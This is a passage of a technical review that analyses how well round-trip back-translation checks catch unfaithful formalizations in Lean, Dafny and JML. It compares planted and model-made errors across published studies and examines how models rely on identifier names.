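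A formal comparison might catch this, because the re-formalizer must choose between the two readings. If it chooses the value, the solver will find a difference. But if the models in the check share a default reading, the re-formalizer will choose the position again and the contract will pass.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that ambiguity is a basic obstacle to faithful formalization. It reports that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. The claim covers all possible texts, so it does not estimate how often ambiguity causes errors in practice.

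### The back-translator adds a missing clause

Consider this constructed Dafny contract:

`method P(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)`
`  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]`

This contract has the same gap as claimcheck's sorting example, because it requires *b* to be in order but not to contain the elements of *a*. A back-translator might still write "returns the elements of *a* in increasing order". The words "the elements of *a*" add the missing requirement that *b* be a permutation of *a*. If the original request was to sort a list, the judge will then accept the contract.

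A model can easily add the missing permutation clause because a method that takes one sequence and returns an ordered one is usually a sorting method, and a good sorting contract includes that clause. A method name such as `Sort` would make the mistake more likely. Unlike the misreading of `range n`, this mistake doesn't require misinterpreting any symbol. A model could explain each part of the contract correctly and still add the clause when asked for a summary.

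Models sometimes repair a text when asked to translate it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the Lean version did not reveal the original error. This is only indirect evidence about back-translators, because the model was translating into Lean and the request for code that compiles favored fixing the mistake.

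### The judge repeats the formalizer's misreading

Even an accurate back-translation doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the requirement. Suppose a statute states that "the notice must reach the tenant no later than 30 days before the hearing". In this constructed example, the formalizer takes it to mean that the notice must arrive during the last 30 days:

`hearing - 30 ≤ notice ∧ notice ≤ hearing`

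The back-translator correctly translates the formula as "the notice arrives at most 30 days before the hearing, and not after it". A notice that arrives five days before the hearing meets this condition but breaks the statute. A judge that reads the statute carefully will reject the formula, but one that makes the same mistake as the formalizer will accept it, because the back-translation will seem to match the statute.

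The back-translation shows this error, so it counts towards *j*, the probability that the judge misses a visible error, instead of *h*, the share of errors that stay hidden. A better judge could catch it, but no judge that sees only the two English texts can catch a truncated subtraction that the back-translator rendered as ordinary subtraction. If the same model is both formalizer and judge, *j* is likely to be higher for errors that came from misreading the requirement than for errors in Lean syntax, because the judge must reread the same difficult sentence.

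### The running example in a formal comparison

A formal comparison replaces the judge with a second formalizer, the *re-formalizer*, which translates the back-translation into a new formula. Suppose the first formalizer has again written a sum over `range n`, and each later step either interprets `range` correctly or mistakenly starts it at 1. The table gives the four combinations, alongside the result of a text comparison.

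| Back-translator | Sum described in *x′* | Re-formalizer | Range in *y′* | Text comparison | Formal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 to n − 1 | correct | `range n` | fails | passes |
| correct | 0 to n − 1 | mistaken | `range (n - 1)` | fails | fails |
| mistaken | 1 to n | correct | `range (n + 1)` | passes | fails |
| mistaken | 1 to n | mistaken | `range n` | passes | passes |

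Suppose only the re-formalizer makes a mistake. It has to express the sum of the integers from 0 to n − 1. It drops the 0, which adds nothing, and wrongly writes the numbers from 1 to n − 1 as `range (n - 1)`. For n = 4, the original formula gives 6 and the new one gives 3, so the solver reports a difference.

The wrong formula passes the formal comparison if the two later steps are both correct or both mistaken. When it fails, the cause is a mistake in exactly one of those steps, unrelated to the original error.

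The correct formula, with `range (n + 1)`, gets the same four verdicts. The round trip reproduces it if both later steps are correct, or if both are mistaken and the description in between is "the sum from 1 to n + 1". If only one step is mistaken, the formula changes. So if the later steps are equally likely to make mistakes whichever formula they receive, the right and wrong formulas are equally likely to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a pass is no evidence that the formula is right.

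### Why a formal comparison never returns to the requirement

The same argument applies to any formal statement. Write B(*y*) for the back-translation of *y*, and R for the re-formalizer. The solver tests whether

R(B(*y*)) is equivalent to *y*

A round trip tests whether re-formalization undoes back-translation, so for a given formula *y*, the chance of passing does not depend on the original requirement. If a formalizer writes `range n` for both "the sum from 1 to n" and "the sum from 0 to n − 1", the formula is equally likely to pass in both cases, although it is faithful only to the second.

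If both later translators are perfect, B(*y*) means the same as *y*, and R(B(*y*)) means the same as B(*y*), so every formal statement passes the check. The first formalizer could turn "sort the list" into "return an empty list", and the result would still pass.

When the check compares texts, a more accurate back-translator hides fewer errors, so fewer unfaithful statements pass. When it compares formal statements, greater accuracy in the steps after the first formalization raises the pass rates of faithful and unfaithful statements alike, and both approach 100%.

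Amrollahi and colleagues call a wrong formalization that the loop reproduces a "semantically different fixed point". If the later translators are perfect, every formalization is a fixed point. Their diagnosis step compares the requirement with the first formalization, as a direct judge would. But the system runs this step only after the two formalizations disagree, so it never diagnoses a wrong formalization that passes the round trip.

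*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) suggests that formalizing a model's description of a formal statement can be easier than formalizing human-written text. In the experiment, models described formal statements from two collections in English. Models then formalized both those descriptions and the human-written versions of the same problems. In seven of eight combinations of models and proof assistants, the first attempt from a model's description was closer to the original formal statement than the first attempt from the human text. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both translations in Lean, the similarity score was 29.3 out of 100 from its own descriptions, compared with 20.6 from the human text.

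The BLEU score counts shared sequences of words and symbols, so it is a poor measure of meaning. The experiment used only reference statements, so it did not test how well the models reproduce unfaithful ones. Still, neither model needed the human text to recover the formal statement from its description. If the same holds for statements that a formalizer got wrong, many of them will pass the round-trip check.

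Mirchev and colleagues use a related test. Their tool, ProofRover, repairs a Dafny program and its contract until they agree, and a model then describes the result in English. To test whether the descriptions are unambiguous, they ask a model to generate new programs from them and count how many the verifier accepts. The descriptions led to more verified programs than the original requests did. This suggests that they are easier to turn into working code, but a clear description of the wrong program would also do well. The description is compared with the requirement only when the developer reads it, as the tool's design intends.

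### Why a pass can still be informative

Real translators make mistakes, and if hard rules tend to cause errors at every step, a pass can still be indirect evidence of faithfulness. For instance, among the Texas rules that repair did not fix, Amrollahi and colleagues found exceptions that the back-translator had restated as positive rules, after which the re-formalizer encoded the opposite meaning.

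Suppose the formalizer gets 90 of 100 easy rules right and 50 of 100 hard ones. Suppose also that the later steps reproduce 90% of the easy rules' formalizations and 50% of the hard rules', whether or not the formalizations are faithful.

| | Easy rules | Hard rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful statements that pass | 81 | 25 | 106 |
| Unfaithful statements that pass | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Share faithful before the check | 90% | 50% | 70% |
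| Share faithful after a pass | 90% | 50% | 76% |

Across all the rules, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 70% to 76%, and a failure lowers it to 57%. But among only the easy rules, or only the hard ones, a pass doesn't change the probability. The check is informative only because it helps separate easy rules from hard ones, so a user who could already tell them apart would learn nothing about faithfulness from the result.

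Ambiguity in the requirement doesn't always disrupt the later steps of a round trip. Once the formalizer chooses a reading, the formal statement may be clear, and the later steps can then translate it without difficulty. The ambiguity affects them only if the back-translator reintroduces it in the English.

Some errors may make a pass more likely. A formalizer that drops a difficult exception produces a simpler statement, which the later steps can reproduce more easily than the faithful version. If most of a formalizer's errors were like this, unfaithful statements could pass more often than faithful ones, and a pass would be evidence that the formalization is unfaithful.

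### Requiring both comparisons

A system that uses a formal comparison can also have a judge compare *x* with *x′*, so that the requirement is part of the check again. In the running example, this would catch the wrong formula in three of the four combinations. The formula would pass only if the back-translator and the re-formalizer both misread `range`.

More generally, suppose a statement passes both comparisons and the judge is right that *x* and *x′* mean the same. If the re-formalizer has translated *x′* correctly, then *y′* is faithful to the requirement. The solver has shown that *y* is equivalent to *y′*, so *y* is faithful too. This argument doesn't assume that the back-translator was right. An unfaithful statement can therefore pass both comparisons only if the judge is wrong, or if the back-translator and the re-formalizer make mistakes that cancel out.

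Requiring both comparisons would catch the incomplete sorting contract if the re-formalizer turned "returns the elements of *a* in increasing order" into a contract with a permutation clause. The new contract would be stronger than the old one, and the solver would find the difference. But the re-formalizer is often the same model as the formalizer, and the sentence it translates means nearly the same thing as the original request, so it may well leave out the permutation clause again.

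## How often round-trip checks accept wrong formalizations

To measure how often a check accepts unfaithful statements, researchers need statements they already know are unfaithful. Some create *planted errors* by taking a correct pair of requirement and formal statement and changing one side, by hand or with a script, so that the two no longer match. Others collect *model-made errors* by having a model formalize many requirements and picking out the statements it got wrong.

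Planted errors are easier to obtain, because whoever plants them knows what is wrong. But they cannot show that the formalizer and the back-translator share a misconception. Suppose a researcher changes `Finset.range (n + 1)` to `Finset.range n` in the running example. If the back-translator reads the range as starting at 1, the check passes the faulty formula. The researcher learns that this back-translator misreads `range`, but not whether formalizers do too, since no formalizer wrote the formula.

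A script plants errors wherever its rules apply, but a model's errors cluster where it misinterprets something, and a second model may well misinterpret the same thing. A false-acceptance rate on planted errors therefore estimates *b*, the probability that an unfaithful statement passes, for a formalizer whose mistakes are unrelated to the back-translator's.

### Planted errors in textbook programs

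The oldest figures come from Clover, which Sun and colleagues tested with GPT-4 in 2023. They wrote 60 short, textbook-level Dafny programs, each with a contract and an English description, and made four faulty versions of each. The Dafny verifier accepts all of the faulty versions.

With up to ten attempts at each test and one success counting as a pass, Clover's full set of six tests accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%) and none of the 240 faulty ones. This result is still compatible with an actual false-acceptance rate of about 1%.

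Only one of the six tests is a text comparison of contract and description. GPT-4 reads the contract, writes three descriptions, and passes the program if it judges any of them equivalent to the original description. This test accepted all 60 correct programs at the first attempt, but it also accepted many faulty ones:

| Class | What differs from the correct program | Rejected in one attempt | Rejected in ten attempts |
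|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | the description | 70% | 57% |
| C2 | the contract, which is weaker | 40% or 60% | 22% |
| C3 | the contract and the description, both weaker | 40% or 60% | 7% |
| C6 | the contract and the code | 70% | 45% |

For C2 and C3, the paper prints "24/60" beside "60%", which cannot both be right. An appendix supports 60% for C2.

In classes C1 and C6, a pass at the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, since all the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones passed. For weakened contracts with ten attempts, the ratio is only 1.3. Sun and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge, GPT-4, which noticed when two descriptions contradicted each other but often overlooked information missing from one of them. In the earlier formula, these count as visible errors that the judge missed.

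The test that caught most of the faulty programs works in the other direction. GPT-4 writes a new contract from the description, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the existing one. The test rejected every program in C2 and C6 and 95% of those in C1 at the first attempt. Planted errors favor this test in particular, because when a person has damaged the contract, GPT-4 only has to formalize the description correctly for Dafny to find a difference. If GPT-4 had written the faulty contract itself, its second version might well contain the same fault.

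### When the requirement has the same gap

In class C3, the contract and the description are missing the same condition. In a constructed example, a program returns the largest element of an array. A full contract requires the result to be one of the elements and at least as large as every element. Someone deletes the first condition and changes the description to "returns a number at least as large as every element". The verifier still accepts the code, because the largest element satisfies the weaker contract.

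A text comparison should pass this pair, because the contract means the same thing as the description. Clover can detect the gap only because it also has the original code. When GPT-4 described the code instead of the contract, the descriptions did not match for 85% of the C3 programs. A developer who asks a model to write everything from one incomplete request has no correct code to compare with.

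The first-attempt rejections in C3 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Some may be false alarms about pairs that agree, and others may be correct because the pairs lost slightly different conditions. Amster and colleagues left the whole class out of their benchmark because the pairs often agree, but not reliably enough to label by rule.

Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on 33 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python by hand, some with accidental errors. Clover accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, six of which were wrong. One of the six tests whether *n* is a perfect square. For the answer "no", its contract requires only that no square strictly between 0 and *n* equals *n*, which is true of every number. The result supports Clover as a whole, but six errors are too few to estimate how often it accepts wrong programs, and people rather than models made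 them.

### Edits that keep the meaning

A judge can also score well on a benchmark of planted errors without assessing what the statements mean. If every faithful statement is in its original form and every unfaithful one contains an edit, the judge can pick out the statements that look edited.

In claimcheck, Amster and colleagues add *controls*, edits that change the text of a formal statement but not its meaning. For example, one control adds "and true" to a statement, and another negates it twice. For Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each edited statement was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the team relied on general laws of logic to show that such edits preserve meaning.

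The benchmark has 3,234 rows: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle, 656 in Rocq and 362 in Dafny. Of the 1,854 faithful rows, 1,029 are controls. The Dafny errors come from Clover's classes C1, C2 and C6. For the other languages, a script created the errors by editing formal versions of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. It negated statements, replaced "for all" with "there exists" and, in Lean only, changed numbers or swapped "less than" and "at most".

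In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations without seeing the requirements, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each back-translation expressed the same guarantee as the original requirement. Sonnet also served as a direct judge. Amster and colleagues tested the direct judge both with only a yes-or-no question and with an added list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. The judge in the text comparison had the same list, so the direct judge with the list is the fairer comparison.

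The score is the average of the percentage of faithful rows that a check accepts and the percentage of unfaithful rows that it rejects. Guessing would give a score of 50.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, bare question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge, informed | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Text comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The text comparison beat the informed direct judge by 4.2 to 6.0 points. To test whether the list had served as an answer key for the controls, the team removed some of the rewrites from it, and the scores changed by less than a point.

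### What a pass is worth on planted errors

An average of two percentages can rise while false acceptances also rise. For Lean and Dafny, the published figures allow the two halves to be separated:

| | Faithful rows accepted (*a*) | Unfaithful rows accepted (*b*) | *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, informed direct judge | 70.5% | 4.1% | 17 |
| Lean, text comparison | 87.4% | 11.6% | 7.5 |
| Dafny, informed direct judge | 85.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
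| Dafny, text comparison | 91.7% | 5.5% | 17 |

The text comparison scored higher on Lean because it rejected fewer faithful statements. But it also accepted nearly three times as many unfaithful ones as the direct judge, so a pass from it is weaker evidence. If 70% of statements are faithful before checking, a statement that passes has about a 95% chance of being faithful with the text comparison and about 98% with the direct judge. However, the direct judge rejects three in ten faithful statements. A developer who must not ship a wrong specification might accept those rejections, but they might be too many for one who has to review each by hand.

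On Dafny, the text comparison does better on both counts, but its ratio of 17 is based on about ten false acceptances among 182 faulty contracts. On Rocq, the ratio is about 43, but 83% of the errors are plain negations, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defects in the benchmark to catch. These ratios depend on which errors the script inserted, and a user's formalizer will produce a different mix of errors.

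The advantage also depends on which model is the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, using a version of claimcheck in which the judge reads both the formal statement and its back-translation. On Lean, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 55.2 as an informed direct judge and 82.2 with the back-translation. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 72.8 to 82.0. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the three, fell slightly, from 95.6 to 95.2, and its two scores differed by less than a point in every language.

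As an informed direct judge, Gemini also outscored Sonnet's text comparison in all four languages. On this benchmark, choosing a better judge helped more than adding a round trip. The team did not test Gemini with the pure text comparison, the version that worked better for Sonnet, so that version might still give Gemini a small gain.

### A 97% pass rate and a 67% hand count

The evidence on model-made errors is less encouraging. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, examined the accuracy reported for Herald, a model that translates mathematics into Lean. Herald's developers had graded its translations of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, by having one language model translate the Lean statements back into English and another compare the results with the original problems. By this measure, 97% of the translations were correct.

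Yousefzadeh and Cao rebuilt the pipeline and got 97% too. Then they inspected the translations by hand, and found that 67% were correct.

If both percentages refer to the same translations, they limit how much evidence a pass can provide. Out of 100 translations, 67 are faithful and 97 pass. Even if all 67 faithful ones pass, 30 of the 33 unfaithful ones must also pass. So *b* is at least 0.91, and the likelihood ratio is at most 1.1. A pass would raise the probability of faithfulness from 67% to 69% at best.

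This result is close to the worst row of the earlier illustrative table, where the back-translation hides 90% of the errors. But we can't conclude from the two percentages that so many errors were hidden, because a judge that accepted nearly every pair of English texts would produce the same result from accurate back-translations.

The same design did much better in Lean Workbook, where 93.5% of the statements that passed were correct. That filter rejected almost three quarters of the statements that Lean had accepted, whereas Herald's rejected 3%. When a third of the statements are wrong, a filter that rejects only 3% leaves most of the errors in, however good its back-translations are. Yousefzadeh and Cao ask researchers to compare a grading pipeline with expert judgment before publishing accuracies based on it, but they do not object to automatic grading in principle.

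### Scores for model-written assertions

Liu and colleagues studied model-made errors in more detail using Monty, the system for JML assertions. They labelled a candidate assertion correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference assertion. Then they tested whether the *conformance score*, Monty's rating of how well the back-translation matches the English sentence, separates correct candidates from incorrect ones.

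They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. With GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the results over all their datasets were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direct judge, with the surrounding code as context | 0.622 |
| Simple round trip, without context | 0.610 |
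| Round trip compared by an entailment model, without context | 0.608 |
| Clause-by-clause round trip, without context | 0.618 |
| Clause-by-clause round trip, with context (Monty's method) | 0.659 |

Every method scores much closer to chance than to a perfect score. Monty's method scores higher than the direct judge, but the gain cannot be credited to back-translation alone, since Monty also checks the clauses in both directions. The simple round trip scores slightly lower than the direct judge, though it also lacked the context. The ranking also changes between datasets. On the 20 tasks with deliberately faulty code, the direct judge scored 0.571 and Monty's method 0.510.

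On the main dataset of 416 tasks, 85.3% of GPT-oss's first candidates were correct, compared with 88.1% of all its candidates that reached Monty's threshold of 0.6. If the first candidates are typical of the rest, reaching the threshold multiplied the odds of correctness by only about 1.3, which is a rough likelihood ratio for the check. Since the check kept 99.2% of the correct candidates, it would also have kept roughly three quarters of the incorrect ones. The ratio is about the same for Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model.

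These figures may understate how well the round trip works. Liu and colleagues count a candidate as wrong whenever it differs from the reference, even if the English sentence allows both readings. In the earlier example about inserting an element into a list, the English sentence doesn't mention null elements. In addition, a model wrote most of the English sentences from the reference assertions, so the sentences may omit details in the reference.

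Monty as a whole does better than its conformance score alone. On the main dataset, 92.8% of the assertions it returned with GPT-oss were correct, compared with 85.3% of first candidates. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 91.6% and 75.0%. The round trip accounts for only part of this improvement, because Monty also discards assertions that don't compile and tests the rest on generated inputs. If one high-scoring candidate passes these tests and another fails them, a simulated user chooses between the two based on the reference.

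One of the datasets contains 66 assertions that are deliberately false of the code. To formalize one correctly, a model has to write an assertion that is recognizably false of the program. Only 16.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's first candidates were correct, and Liu and colleagues suspect a bias towards assertions that look valid. Monty returned an assertion for 22 of the 66 tasks, and five were correct. A similar bias could lead the back-translator to describe what the code should do instead of translating an odd assertion faithfully. However, the experiment does not distinguish such a bias from a general lack of ability, and GPT-oss's conformance score was more discriminating on this dataset than on any other (AUC 0.744).

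### Formal comparison on statutes

In the Texas study, Amrollahi and colleagues tested a formal comparison on models' own errors. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 formalize 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules.

Amrollahi and colleagues had no reference formalizations to grade against, so they used a separate model to compare each rule with its back-translation. The model estimates whether one text implies or contradicts the other, and a rule shows *drift* if the model finds the two texts contradictory or unrelated. Across all the repair methods they tried, about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's check showed drift, compared with 29% of those that failed.

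The gap existed before any repair, when drift occurred in 39 of 258 passing cases and 47 of 195 failing ones. The check passed 60% of the cases without drift and 45% of those with drift. If drift reliably indicated unfaithfulness, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of faithfulness.

The drift labels are not reliable, because they come from a general-purpose entailment model with a known tendency to rely on shared words. Amrollahi and colleagues call its signal noisy. Random mistakes in the labels would pull the ratio towards 1, so the true ratio could be higher. The labels also depend on the back-translation, so an error that the back-translation hides would not show up as drift. The 16% is therefore not a false-acceptance rate, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

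The blind human check gives better labels, but only for 25 rules. One author, who has training in formal methods, read these rules and their formalizations from the Claude runs without seeing the solver's verdicts. The four faults mentioned earlier, one among the 14 passing formalizations and three among the 11 failing ones, were all minor. Each faulty formalization was mostly right but had one detail wrong, such as a bound or a qualifier.

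If faults were unrelated to the verdict, a split at least this favorable to the check would occur by chance about one time in five. One fault in 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about a third. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed, which matters because every fault is a matter of detail.

How the team chose the sample also affects the result. They selected rules by verdict, so 44% of the sample had failed, although only about 15% of the rules in the two Claude runs still failed after repair. In the unweighted sample, 62% of faithful formalizations pass and 25% of faulty ones do, a ratio of 2.5. If the sample represents the rules after repair, weighting it to match the full runs raises these figures to 88% and 61% and lowers the ratio to 1.5. That ratio is about what one would expect if a pass mainly indicates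 that a rule was easy to translate.

The same annotator also read the failing cases to find the step where the meaning first changed, and agreed with the system's diagnosis in seven of 11. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis can lead to a false acceptance, because it can make the formalizations agree without fixing the original fault.

### Planted and model-made errors side by side

| Study | Errors | Comparison | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
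|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, classes C1 and C6, one attempt | planted | text | 3.3 |
| Amster and colleagues, Lean | planted | text | 7.5 |
| Amster and colleagues, Dafny | planted | text | 17 |
| Yousefzadeh and Cao | model-made | text | at most 1.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, main dataset | model-made | text | about 1.3 |
| Amrollahi and colleagues, human check | model-made | formal | about 1.5 |

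All the ratios for model-made errors are lower than those for planted errors. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but it isn't proof of them, because the studies also used different models, languages and prompts. The model-made errors may also be subtler than the planted ones, and so harder for any reader to notice, even one that doesn't share the formalizer's misconceptions. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give the same model-made errors to back-translators that are more and less closely related to the formalizer.

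### Why two comparisons with a direct judge disagree

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, also compared a round trip with a direct judge, but the direct judge did better, the opposite of claimcheck's result. According to Amster and colleagues, the comparison used DeepSeek-V3 throughout, on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. The round trip reached an F1 score of 0.65 and the direct judge 0.85.

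F1 combines the share of accepted statements that are faithful with the share of faithful statements that the check accepts. It depends on how many statements were faithful to begin with. If half were, a check that accepted everything would score 0.67. F1 also falls when a check rejects faithful statements, so the round trip's lower score does not prove that it accepted more unfaithful ones. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. On Lean, claimcheck's text comparison had the better average but also the higher false-acceptance rate.

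Judge strength does not explain the rest, because weaker judges gained the most from a back-translation in claimcheck. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model from the same developer as DeepSeek-V3, gained 27 points on Lean. If DeepSeek-V3 was a weak judge, the round trip should have helped it. A weak back-translator would explain the result better. DeepSeek-V3 had to both write and compare the English descriptions, whereas claimcheck used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write them. Poor descriptions would make the round trip less accurate than a direct judge that reads the Lean statement itself.

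Prompts probably matter too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 54.7 on Lean, barely above guessing, when Amster and colleagues asked it a bare yes-or-no question with its reasoning mode off. An older DeepSeek model reached an F1 of 0.85 as a direct judge, which suggests that it had either a more helpful prompt or easier material. Within claimcheck, adding the list of rewrites and typical errors raised one direct judge's score by as much as 15 points. The back-translator in claimcheck had instructions to omit structure that carries no meaning, such as double negations. This helps on a benchmark where such structure is common, but formalizers seldom add redundant structure such as "and true" to a theorem. But the controls cannot explain claimcheck's whole advantage, because its text comparison also accepted more of the unedited faithful statements than the informed direct judge did.

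The type of error could explain a reversal even if the models and prompts were equally good in both studies. A negation or a changed number usually survives translation into English, so the back-translation shows it clearly. The errors models make in Lean often involve types and conventions, such as subtraction that stops at 0, and an ordinary English sentence can omit these even when the back-translator interprets them correctly. A direct judge reads the Lean text itself, so it may detect that the variables are natural numbers. Shared misreadings would make the round trip miss more errors, but they could mislead the direct judge too.

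Error type by itself doesn't predict a gap as large as the one in *Mathesis*. The errors in Monty were model-made too, yet the simple round trip and the direct judge scored almost the same, at 0.610 and 0.622. The most likely cause seems to be a weak back-translator combined with errors that English tends to obscure, but no published comparison varies these factors one at a time. A direct test would take one set of model-written statements with expert labels, plant errors in copies of the faithful ones, and run both checks on the original and altered statements with the same models and prompts. If the direct judge did better only on the model-made errors, the type of error would be responsible.

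## Back-translators that copy names and wording

A back-translation can match the requirement even if the back-translator never worked out what the formula means. Formal text usually contains some English, in its *identifiers* (the names of functions, variables, predicates and theorems) and often in comments or *docstrings* (descriptions attached to a piece of code). A formalizer that has read "remove the front element" will probably name its method `remove_front`. If the back-translator turns that name into a sentence, it repeats the requirement's wording, and the judge finds a match.

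Dafny's verifier treats `remove_front` and `foo` alike because it doesn't check whether a method's name agrees with its contract. Comparing the back-translation with the requirement should test the contract, but a back-translator that copies names and wording can repeat the requirement's words without relying on the contract.

### A method that removes the wrong end

Amster and colleagues illustrate claimcheck with a faulty contract derived from one of Clover's textbook programs. The requirement is to remove the front element from the array *a* and return the resulting array *c*. The contract belongs to a method named `remove_front`. It assumes that *a* is not empty, and its only guarantee is

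`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

A Dafny slice `a[i..j]` starts at position i and stops just before position j, so this clause keeps everything except the last element. For the input [4, 7, 9], the contract specifies [4, 7] instead of the required [7, 9]. The clause should have used `a[1..]`.

A back-translator that relied on the name would write "returns the array *a* without its front element", and the judge would accept the contract. Claude Haiku 4.5 could see the name but read the clause correctly. It described *c* as the elements of *a* from index 0 to a.Length − 1, adding "all elements except the last one". Without that phrase, many readers would take the range to cover the whole array. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rejected the contract.

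If `remove_front` is renamed `foo` and nothing else changes, the word "front" no longer occurs in the contract, so the back-translator has to work out from the indexes which element is removed. It could still misread the slice, but it can no longer produce the right sentence from the wrong clause by copying the name.

A little copying can do a lot of damage. Suppose that a back-translator copies the name in a share *k* of cases without reading the formula, and that the judge accepts every such copy. In the remaining cases, let faithful statements pass with probability 0.9 and unfaithful ones with probability 0.1, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The overall pass rates are then

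*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.9

*b* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.1

The ratio falls to 6.2 at *k* = 0.05 and to 3.3 at *k* = 0.2. The pass rate of faithful statements rises from 0.9 to 0.92 at *k* = 0.2, so a developer who tried the check only on correct specifications would think the names had improved the check.

### How much models rely on names

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, noticed this copying in models that summarize code. They took Python functions paired with their developers' descriptions and measured how many of the word fragments in a description also occur in the code. The name `get_vid_from_url`, for example, already contains much of its function's description. Summaries by CodeT5 and Llama 2 shared more fragments with the code than the developers' descriptions did. The models also scored better on functions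 whose reference descriptions overlapped more with the code.

Overlap alone doesn't prove that a model ignored the logic, since a good summary may use the same words as a well-chosen name. Removing the names is a better test. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the names in Java and Python code with random strings and retrained GraphCodeBERT, a small model by today's standards, on the altered code. One task was to find the function that fits an English description among 999 others. On a scale where 100 means the right function always ranks first, the model's score fell from 70.4 to 17.4 for Java and from 68.2 to 24.1 for Python.

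The other task, deciding whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing, involves no English, and its score fell only from 94.9 to 86.8. Back-translation is more like the search task, because it also connects code with English.

Larger models depend on names less, but still considerably. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarize code before and after replacing its names. The code included realistic classes with descriptive names from ClassEval, and programming contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, where many variables have names like `a` or `n`. GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100 for how well they captured the code's purpose and behavior.

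| Model | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, names replaced | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs is a game of Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game and explained how a player wins when the code had names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. Without those names, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and never identified the game.

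These scores don't quite measure what a round trip needs, because a summary scores well for stating the code's purpose and badly for giving a literal account of each line. A literal account may be better for back-translation, since it describes what the code does instead of what someone wanted it to do. Still, the drop on ClassEval suggests that the models had taken much of the purpose from the names, so wrong names might have led to wrong summaries.

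Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output for a given input, which depends only on the program's logic. Replacing the names lowered the share of correct first answers from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The researchers suspect that familiar names help a model recall similar programs from its training data. A contract named `Sort` might prompt the same kind of recall in a back-translator.

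### Wrong names that a model keeps

In the `remove_front` contract, the name and the clause contradict each other. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, studied how Claude Opus 4.6 handles such contradictions. Tools that scramble JavaScript to make it hard to read can move names into an encoded table, which a model has to decode to restore the code. Guzmán Lorenzo put false names in the table, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart.

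The false names appeared in the restored code in all eight baseline runs on a physics simulation and in all five on a path-finding program. In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, Claude used a false name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or in the surrounding text. Guzmán Lorenzo was the only person who scored these descriptions and knew which names were false while scoring.

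Telling the model to check the names didn't help. Nine of 12 runs included this instruction, and some of those also warned that the table might contain adversarial names, but all 12 runs kept the false names. Asking Claude to write a fresh implementation worked much better. False names remained in at most one of five runs on the simulation and in none on the path-finding program.

On readable code, however, Claude corrected the false names in every test. Each test was a single exploratory run, and the study covers two programs and almost entirely one model. But contracts are normally readable, so the result is a reason to expect a capable back-translator to detect that `remove_front` removes the wrong element.

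Claimcheck's results on Dafny also support that expectation. Of its 182 faulty pairs, 120 have a damaged contract and an unchanged requirement. In those, the method's name still fits the requirement, so copying it would produce a false acceptance. The other 62 have a changed requirement, so the name fits the contract and copying it would help the judge reject the pair. Claimcheck accepted about ten faulty pairs. Even if all ten were among the 120, it rejected about 92% of that group.

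That result puts an upper limit on how often Haiku copied a name on these programs, but the programs are short and show most of their logic directly. When a contract relies on several helper predicates, the back-translator sees less of the logic and has more names it could copy instead.

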